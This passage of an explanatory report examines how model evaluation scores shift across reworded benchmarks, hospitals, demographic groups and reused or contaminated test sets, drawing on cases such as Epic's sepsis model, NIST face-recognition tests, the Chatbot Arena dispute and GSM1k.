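The count of 28 models is a poor measure of the size of the drop. When a benchmark has thousands of questions, a model scores nearly the same on all 1,000 versions, so even a small decline puts the original score outside their range. The rewordings may also be slightly worse questions than the originals. Lunardi and colleagues found the same average accuracy, 54 percent, on the first and the fifth rewording, which suggests that quality didn't decline from one to the next. But all five could still have lost some clarity, and the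 planned checks by people had not yet been done.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why a change of wording can shift a whole score instead of averaging out. They treat the result on a question as the model's ability on that question, plus an effect of the wording, plus noise. The wording effects would cancel over many questions if each question's wording were picked at random from the natural ways to ask it. But a benchmark has one wording per question, and the same few people or the same procedure usually produced them all. The wordings therefore share a style, and a model that does well with that style gains on every question. Adding questions by the same writers does not remove the advantage, as with any selection bias.

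*SPENCE* (2026) reworded questions that people put to databases and found that the changes had little effect on accuracy on BIRD, a newer benchmark, but a larger effect on three older ones. One possible reason is that models had seen the older questions in training. The same suspicion led researchers to build GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems.

### Why the order of models often survives

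Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on both tests is (τ + 1)/2. Lunardi and colleagues found τ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so more than 95 percent of model pairs kept the same order when the questions were reworded.

Tests built from different material can agree almost as well. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared 29 language models on exams written in a country's own language and on MMLU translated into that language. For three of the native tests, τ was between 0.87 and 0.89, and the five best models were the same as on the translated MMLU. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 models that sort library texts by subject, and found a similar order on an artificial test collection and two natural ones. In image recognition, *The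 Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that scores fell sharply but rankings stayed stable on LAIONet and ImageNot, two newer alternatives to ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could come about. Like the mixed model that Keller and colleagues tried, it rests on the difference between a model's skill, s, and a picture's difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², then

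accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take two models with skills of 1.35 and 0.25, and let σ be 1. On a test with an average difficulty of 0, they score 83 and 57 percent. Raise the average difficulty to 0.5 and they score 73 and 43 percent. Both scores fall a long way, the order stays the same, and the weaker model loses more. These made-up numbers come close to the real results for the best ImageNet model and AlexNet, though Recht and colleagues warn against taking the model for the true explanation.

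The models' ranking stays the same here because a more skilled model does better at every level of difficulty. When that assumption fails, the ranking can change, as in the earlier example where one model was better on easy cases and the other on hard ones.

### Where the order changes

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, found such a reversal among twelve image models that had learned their visual features without labels. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, the top three kept their places and no model moved by more than three places. On sketches of the same kinds of object, DINO and SwAV, the best two models on ImageNet, fell to eighth and seventh place. DINO had led another model, MoCo, by 0.7 points on the original photographs, but trailed it by 6.9 points on the sketches. Drawings have no colour or texture, so recognising them depends on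 different features from recognising photographs. The exception among the language tests, a test of factual knowledge about Sweden, also involved a change of content. *Gold vs. Translation* found a τ of only 0.51 between this test and the translated questions, which means that the two disagreed on about one pair of models in four.

Rankings can also change when the models are of different kinds. When Volkov and colleagues applied their corrected labels to the old ImageNet pictures, models trained specifically to classify images gained up to 1.2 points, while language models that accept images gained 5 to 6. The corrected labels could easily have reversed the ranking of two models from different groups, while barely changing comparisons within a group. Nearly all the models in the 2019 study were trained on the same pictures, which probably made their rankings more stable than a mixed group's.

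Rankings are also less reliable when models have nearly the same score. Lunardi and colleagues' models had average scores from 24 percent, about what guessing gives, to 87 percent, and almost any sensible test would put most of such a group in the same order. A buyer is more likely to be comparing a few models near the top. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test with 899 questions, the same model came first in 94 percent of draws of half the questions, but the test couldn't reliably separate models less than about 2 points apart. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that scores on ImageNet's original labels predicted scores on corrected labels less well for the best models than for the rest.

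A close ranking can also depend on which family of related models the questions happen to suit. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for questions on which one family did better than its overall results would predict. It split the models into two groups with different owners, and on all five benchmarks the same questions tended to favour the same families in both groups. On one benchmark, this didn't lead to an unusual number of reversals between near-tied models, so the pattern doesn't always affect rankings.

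### Choosing a model and checking a claim

A shift that lowers two models' scores equally doesn't affect the choice between them. A buyer who picked the top ImageNet model from the old scores would still have got one of the best on the new pictures, where it scored 72.2 percent, the same as the new leader. The shift matters much more to a verifier who requires 75 percent, because at least 30 models met that requirement on the old pictures and none met it on the new ones.

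Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, measured this contrast for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. He used agents' results on some of the tasks in each of eight benchmarks to predict how they would do on the whole benchmark. With the best methods of selecting tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for agents that ran on unfamiliar software. The predicted scores were less reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every agent the average score, their accuracy fell from 0.90 in the easiest setting to 0.65 for unfamiliar software and 0.54 in another setting. On one web-browsing benchmark, it fell below 0 while the ranking correlation stayed above 0.90. Some agreement was guaranteed because the selected tasks were part of the full benchmark, so predictions of both rankings and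 scores might be worse for a wholly new set of tasks.

*EvalBuilder* (2026) uses language models to build cheaper versions of existing benchmarks. It checks the tested models' ranking and scores separately, because a rebuilt test can preserve the ranking while shifting all the scores or bringing them closer together.

The size of a model's lead may also change on a new test set. The best CIFAR-10 model was 5.4 points ahead of VGG on the original test set and 10.6 points ahead on the new one. A buyer deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price needs to know the size of the lead as well as the ranking.

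No standard adjustment turns a published score into a realistic one. The three ImageNet sets came from one pool of photographs, and the right adjustment would have been −11.8, −3.2 or +2.1 points depending on how the researchers selected photographs from it. To find the adjustment for her own cases, a verifier would have to run models with known scores on a sample of those cases. If she can get the model she is checking, she can measure its accuracy directly on the same sample.

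## How scores change across places, periods and groups

A rebuilt test set is made as much like the original as possible, but a model may be used on cases from another hospital, a later year or a different group of people. The premise of population is that the test cases come from where people will use the model. External validation checks this directly by testing a finished model on data from a place, period or group other than those its developers used. Internal validation uses cases that the developers held back from their own data.

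Medicine has the longest history of external validation, probably because hospitals record what later happens to each patient, so a second hospital can test a model on its own records. Some medical journals require external validation in any article that introduces a model (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*).

These studies usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

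### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 11 results from outside studies. These results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range, with a pooled average of 0.65. One of the studies, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 33 percent of the patients with sepsis, and 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

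Part of the gap comes from how sepsis cases were identified. Epic had used billing codes alone. The Michigan researchers thought this method too imprecise to be useful to doctors, though they didn't call Epic's analysis wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Results also differed among nine hospitals that one team tested together, using more than 800,000 patient encounters, and the definition can't explain those differences. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very sick.

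In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had just started using it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
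| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Alarm setting that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Epic's own tests had given it an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and it scored above that range at two of the four health systems and slightly below it at one. The 95 percent interval for each AUROC extends only about 0.01 either way, so chance can't account for the spread of 0.10 between sites.

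Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections that patients bring with them than infections that start in hospital. Emory and MetroHealth had more of the first kind. Michigan and Oregon are referral centres with sicker patients, who stay longer and each receive many more predictions.

The alarm settings differed even more than the AUROCs. An alarm at a score of 35 catches 60 percent of sepsis cases at MetroHealth. Michigan needs an alarm at 14 to catch the same share, so it would miss more cases if it used MetroHealth's setting.

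The results from different sites aren't fully comparable. The model's early scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without one. That removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 percent at Emory. Doctors were also already seeing the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and because those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, the alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as a case. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

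### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

A model can also rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer at the developers' sites but has nothing to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, Mount Sinai images, or both, and measured the AUROC on images not used in training.

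| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test images, much higher than on either set alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of NIH's, so anyone who can tell which hospital an image came from can guess the diagnosis quite well.

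The size of this effect follows from the definition of the AUROC, which is the probability that a rule ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, with ties counted as half. In about 73 percent of such pairs from the pooled data, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right. In another 25 percent, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule does no better than chance. It gets the remaining 2 percent wrong. Its AUROC is therefore 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which does not use the contents of the X-ray.

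The networks could easily have used the hospital an image came from as a clue to pneumonia. A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals explained the scores, the researchers built artificial training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher than one trained on equal rates on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

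The Indiana results are rather uncertain because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Neither of the networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse in Indiana than on images from its own hospital, but with so few cases a moderate drop could go unnoticed.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when its testers compared fracture patients with others matched for age, sex, weight and other traits. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order. The first test had used a random split of images from the same hospitals, so the shortcut worked as well on the test images as on the training images.

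### Patients, measurements and time

Even a model that doesn't rely on shortcuts will score differently if the patients differ. Part of the difference comes from spectrum bias, which affects any medical test. But the AUROC also depends on how varied the patients are, because it measures how well a model tells them apart. Age alone identifies many of the people at high risk of a heart attack in a group aged 20 to 90, but it doesn't help when everyone is about 65. In an external test of 104 models for heart and vascular disease, the median AUROC was 0.64, down from 0.76 in the developers' data. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to the test patients being more alike, because their data came from clinical trials, which tend to admit a narrower range of people.

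Hospitals also record the same facts differently. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, doctors recorded hormonal therapy use in anywhere from roughly 0 to 20 percent of their patients. Some doctors asked more carefully than others, and they disagreed about what counts as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this entry gets different inputs for similar patients, depending on the doctor. More careful measurement at a new hospital can make the model perform worse, because the model learned from less careful measurements.

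A model's score can also change with how the outcome is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested one locally trained model within a single health system, and the model's results differed substantially depending on the definition of sepsis.

The relation between the inputs and the right answer may change over time, which machine-learning researchers call concept drift. One example is EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent, while the rate the model predicted rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent. Surgery and anaesthesia had improved, so a patient with the same risk factors was more likely to survive, and surgeons may have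 become more willing to operate on patients with a high predicted risk.

EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no steady decline, so the model could still rank patients by risk. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would not have noticed that the model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates, had become much worse. Predicted risks were about 1.4 times the actual rates at the start and 2.7 times at the end.

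A useful model can make its own predictions wrong. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, fewer of them develop the complication than it predicted, and the model seems to overestimate the risk.

Some changes in score are harder to explain. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays on two datasets from the same institution. The model scored 0.76 on the first, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. The second dataset started only a month after the first, so they overlap for most of a year, and the passage of time may not fully explain the drop.

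### The average site and the next site

A verifier who reads a multi-site study usually wants to know how the model will do at her own site, which wasn't in it. Statisticians approach this with a random-effects model, which treats the tested sites as a random draw from all the sites where people might use the model. Each site has its own true score:

score at site j = μ + uⱼ

where μ is the average over all sites and uⱼ is the amount by which site j differs from it. The standard deviation of the uⱼ is written τ. It describes real differences between sites, so testing more patients at each site doesn't reduce it.

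Suppose k sites have each tested so many cases that their sampling errors are negligible. The average of their scores then has a standard error of τ/√k. The score at a new site can differ from that average for two reasons: the average is only an estimate of μ, and the new site has its own uⱼ. Adding the two variances, τ²/k and τ², and taking the square root gives

standard error for a new site = τ × √(1 + 1/k)

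A range computed from this is called a prediction interval. Suppose ten sites average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. The multiplier is 2.26, as it is for any ten clusters.

| Quantity | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all sites | 0.05/√10 = 0.016 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Score at the next site | 0.05 × √1.1 = 0.052 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

With a thousand sites, the confidence interval for the average score would shrink to almost nothing, but the prediction interval for a new site would still run from about 0.70 to 0.90. A study that reports only the confidence interval can make a model look much more dependable than it is.

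A single external validation gives no estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the model's true scores across sites. If the verifier knew from other evidence that τ was 0.05, the difference between two sites' true scores would have a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. A score of 0.80 at another hospital would then be compatible with a score from 0.66 to 0.94 at the verifier's own hospital.

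The results for Epic's first sepsis model show the same contrast. Patel and colleagues give an interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for the average site. Their 11 results have a standard deviation of 0.063. With equal weights, the formula gives a prediction interval of 0.50 to 0.79 for the next hospital, so the model might be fairly useful there or no better than chance.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. Nine of the 11 results come from one study of networked hospitals and the other two from the University of Michigan, so they are not independent. When Wong and colleagues ran the old model alongside the new one at their four health systems, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the highest value lies above the interval. They used a different definition of sepsis, so their results aren't strictly comparable with the other 11, but a buyer's hospital may also define sepsis differently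 from the published ones.

Multi-site studies often also report I², the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. It was 99.7 percent for the sepsis model, but when every hospital tests tens of thousands of patients, chance contributes so little that even trivial differences between hospitals would give a high I². The prediction interval is a better guide to the size of the differences because it is in the same units as the score.

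Prediction intervals for calibration can be very wide. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model of the risk of dying in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The prediction interval for the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.87. For calibration, measured as actual deaths divided by predicted deaths, it was 0.23 to 1.89. At a new hospital, the model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

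### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ from place to place and change over time, so performance will too. One external validation measures a model's performance in one place, during one period and on one kind of patient. A good result doesn't justify calling the model "externally valid", a phrase they would like people to stop using.

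Van Calster and colleagues also criticise the rule that a model passes if the confidence interval from the new site includes the original score. Smaller studies have wider intervals, so a model can pass more easily when researchers collect less data. The pneumonia network trained at NIH would have passed under this rule in Indiana, where the interval of 0.644 to 0.807 includes its original score of 0.750. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, and Indiana had 39. Van Calster and colleagues also worry that requiring an external validation for publication encourages researchers to report one favourable site.

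One objection is that this argument asks for certainty, which no test provides. People reasonably drive over bridges even though engineers can't prove that they will survive every future storm. Van Calster and colleagues raise a version of this objection, asking whether a model is "never good enough". They say consistent results from dozens of varied, recent sites would be important and reassuring, but would not guarantee how the model performs at a new site or in the future.

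The prediction interval makes the reply more precise. Suppose a model's scores at 40 sites average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The prediction interval for a new site is 0.81 to 0.89, so a buyer who needs 0.75 has good reason to expect it if her hospital resembles the 40. That seems a sensible meaning for "validated", and variation between places doesn't rule it out. The argument about time is harder to answer, because only later data can show how the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, however many hospitals are tested in the same year.

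Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "validation". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the term ill defined and warns that readers may wrongly take it as a sign of approval, when many models that have undergone validation perform poorly. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating where, when and on whom they tested the model, and how it performed.

### Groups inside an average

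A score can be accurate for a site as a whole but badly misstate how well the model does for some of the people there. Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the cases, so a small group has little effect on it. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time for most people but only 60 percent of the time for a group that makes up 2 percent of cases. Its overall accuracy is 94.3 percent, 0.7 points lower than if the group did as well as everyone else. On a random test of 1,000 cases, the standard error is also about 0.7 points.

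Reporting a small group's score separately gives only a rough estimate if the test includes about 20 of its members. If the model is right for 12 of them, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on the group runs from 39 to 78 percent. To measure a small group well, an evaluator has to deliberately collect extra cases from it.

Face recognition has some of the largest known differences between groups. A program gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The match is false if the photographs show different people. NIST tests programs that developers submit, and sets one threshold for each program so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then measures the rate separately for pairs of strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains.

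NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that one face recognition program had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65 at the same threshold. The second rate is more than 200 times the first. If women like these made up 1 percent of comparisons and everyone else had the Polish men's rate, the women would account for 69 percent of false matches, but the program's overall accuracy would fall only from 99.994 to 99.980 percent.

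Even the best face recognition programs make far more false matches for some groups than for others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that the top performer in NIST's tests as of March 2025 had 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Across the ten best programs, the false match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

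The most extreme ratios may be unreliable. Narrow groups have fewer photographs, so their rates are noisy, and dividing one noisy rate by another adds to the noise. Some countries may also have more photographs filed under the wrong name, which would look like false matches. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that his firm sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice. Correcting for these problems could shrink the most extreme ratios considerably, but the problems are less likely to explain a 23-fold average across ten programs and many age groups.

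NIST found these differences in false matches between groups even with well-lit frontal portraits, so poor photographs don't explain them either. It attributes them to training data that lacks diversity and to developers who didn't train their programs to equalise the rates. The differences are much smaller in some programs than in others. The opposite error, failing to match two photographs of the same person, varies much less between groups but depends heavily on image quality. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one leading program missed about 1 match in 500 when comparing police mugshots and about 1 in 30 when comparing kiosk photographs with visa photographs.

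### Testing a general-purpose model on an employer's own tasks

General-purpose language models are used by many different groups for different tasks, so each employer that adopts one is in effect a new site. Two models with the same benchmark score may perform differently on one firm's work, because the benchmark and the firm's tasks can require different mixes of skills. An employer can compare the models by grading both on a sample of its own tasks.

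If tasks take a long time to grade, the sample may be small, and even a large gap between models can be uncertain. Suppose one model leads by an average of 15 points over ten tasks, and the difference has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The average difference then has a standard error of 8 points and a 95 percent interval from about −3 to 33, so the two models could be equally good at this employer's work.

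## Test sets that were hand-picked, reused or seen in training

An employer who compares models on its own tasks can choose those tasks before anybody sees an answer. People who read published scores can't be sure the tests were chosen that way. A test is fresh only if nobody used its answers to choose or train the model, or to choose the test. It isn't fresh if a seller runs several tests and reports the best result, if a developer keeps whichever version of a model did best on the test, or if the test questions were in the training data. In these cases the score will tend to be too high, even if every published number is accurate.

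### The best of ten test sets

Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time in use. Its seller draws ten independent test sets of 500 random cases each and publishes only the highest score. A single score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. The highest of several independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, a known number of standard deviations above the centre. If c is that number, then

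average published score = accuracy in use + c × standard error

For ten test sets, c is 1.54, so the published score averages 73.2 percent. Every case was chosen at random and marked correctly, so the extra 3.2 points come from leaving out the other nine scores.

| Test sets tried | c | Overstatement, 500 cases each | Overstatement, 100 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |
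| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

A confidence interval does little to correct for picking the best of ten sets. The usual 95 percent interval for that set lies entirely above 70 percent nearly a quarter of the time, compared with about 3 percent of the time for a single set.

Larger test sets shrink the overstatement here because the seller can exploit only chance differences between scores. They help much less if the sets come from different places. Suppose the model's true accuracy varies between ten hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of ten 500-case scores, one from each hospital, then exceeds the average hospital's accuracy by 8.3 points. With unlimited cases from every hospital, the gap would still be 7.7 points.

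Researchers who develop forecasting methods have this kind of choice, since they typically test on three to six public datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods for predicting series such as monthly sales or daily traffic. For each method, they searched for the small group of datasets on which it ranked highest. With three datasets, 7 of the 13 methods could rank first and 12 could reach the top three. With four datasets, 6 could rank first and 10 could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40 percent, but 10 methods could still reach the top three.

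Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A researcher could still have presented Informer as the best method on five datasets, and TCN on six. These results don't show how often researchers do this. Roque and colleagues also count an accidentally unrepresentative choice of datasets as cherry-picking.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) illustrates the problem using a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets the researchers chose to show, but results on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. A reader who saw only those twenty could not have known whether the researchers picked them before or after seeing the results.

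### A selected sample that looks random

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how a dishonest company could hand-pick a test set that passes an auditor's check, even when the auditor compares its cases with the population. In the paper's scenario, the company makes decisions that favour one group, then publishes some of its records as proof that it treats both groups alike.

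In their main example, a lender has 1,000 applicants whose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It approves people in the favoured group if their income is above 0.3 and everyone else if it is above 0.5, so the approval rates are about 70 and 50 percent. The lender publishes 200 records and wants both rates to look like 60 percent, so it has to include too many rejected people from the favoured group and too many approved people from the other. An algorithm finds the selection that has the desired approval rates and otherwise stays as close as possible to the full records, because picking people at random within each category would distort the incomes. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one set of points into the other.

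The auditor had the incomes of 200 other, honestly drawn applicants, but not the lender's decisions about them. She used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the income level where two samples differ most in the share of people below it. The test flagged the hand-picked sample in about 5 percent of trials, the same rate as for an honestly drawn one, even though the apparent gap in approval rates had fallen from 20 points to less than 10.

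The test fails because the lender has to distort the sample only slightly, raising the share of published applicants in the favoured group with incomes below 0.3 from 30 to 40 percent. With about 100 people per group in each sample, the test can detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. With 1,000 per group, 6 points would be enough, so this fraud would probably be detected. But real records have many features besides income, and Fukuchi and colleagues found that tests on many features at once were very weak. They repeated the experiment with court records scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The company published 2,000 of 4,000 records, and its selection was as close to an independent set of records as a random selection would have been.

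A seller could inflate an accuracy score in the same way, by replacing some of the cases the model got wrong with similar-looking cases it got right. The auditor's main problem is that she sees the lender's decisions only for people the lender selected. If she could run the lender's model on her own 200 applicants, she would find approval rates of about 70 and 50 percent, a gap almost three times its standard error.

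### Keeping the model that did best

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests several models on one test set. If ten versions of a model are all 70 percent accurate and their results are unrelated, the best score on a 500-question test will again average 73.2 percent, an overstatement of 3.2 points. Versions of one model usually succeed on many of the same questions, which reduces the overstatement because luck that all versions share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If their scores have a correlation of r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 1.6 points.

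Much larger errors are possible if the developer also learns from each result, which is known as adaptive overfitting. Suppose a developer submits 100 sheets of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with a secret answer key, and receives a score for each sheet. The best sheet will score about 54 percent. The developer can do better by reversing all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50 percent, so that the sheets are right about 51.3 percent of the time on average. Answering every question with the majority vote of these sheets would then score about 60 percent, or about 71 percent with 500 sheets. The developer would still get 50 percent on new questions, because the scores only gave information about this one answer key.

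*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a defence called the reusable holdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can access the test set only through an algorithm. In one version, the algorithm compares a model's scores on the training data and the test set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added, so the developer doesn't learn the exact score. Developers therefore learn something new about the test set only when a model has failed to generalise.

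A reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of bad ideas. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that number grows with the square of the number of test cases. Ordinary developers may overfit less than the guesser with his 500 sheets, since the rebuilt ImageNet test showed no clear sign of adaptive overfitting after years of shared use of the original.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

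In 2025, a public dispute arose over the selection of models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies were privately testing several unreleased versions and did not have to publish all the scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, when it was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. To see how much scores could differ by chance, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

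LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. In one of the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena objected that this figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The simulation is also hard to rely on because the paper's main text gives a gain of only about 50 points for twenty versions. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It added that the scores 1052 and 1069 are within each other's margins of error.

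The differences are within the margin of error, but a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting those differences. The two entries had margins of about 21 points either way, so their standard errors were about 11 points. The best of ten identical entries would then be about 17 points too high, by the formula for the best of several scores. LMArena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 entries implies a standard error of about 5, as expected with more votes per entry. The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck are therefore compatible, and the size of the bias depends on how many votes each version had when the company chose.

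New votes then reduce the bias. If a company chooses a version after 3,000 votes and those votes still count, another 3,000 will halve the overstatement. LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

Versions can also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is a fair reply if buyers want what the voters want and receive the version they voted on, but with Llama 4, buyers could not count on either. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly released version to the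 leaderboard.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew they could test many versions, while LMArena says that any company may do so and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024.

### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

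Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data, so the model may remember the answers. It is especially likely with language models because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people also publish tests.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for contamination by writing a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written entirely by people. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The researchers then dropped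 170 so the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

They also checked whether the new problems were harder, which had been the trouble with the rebuilt ImageNet test. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have included GSM8k, did about equally well on the old and new problems.

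Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. At a score of 80 percent, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 points but not one of 8. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests.

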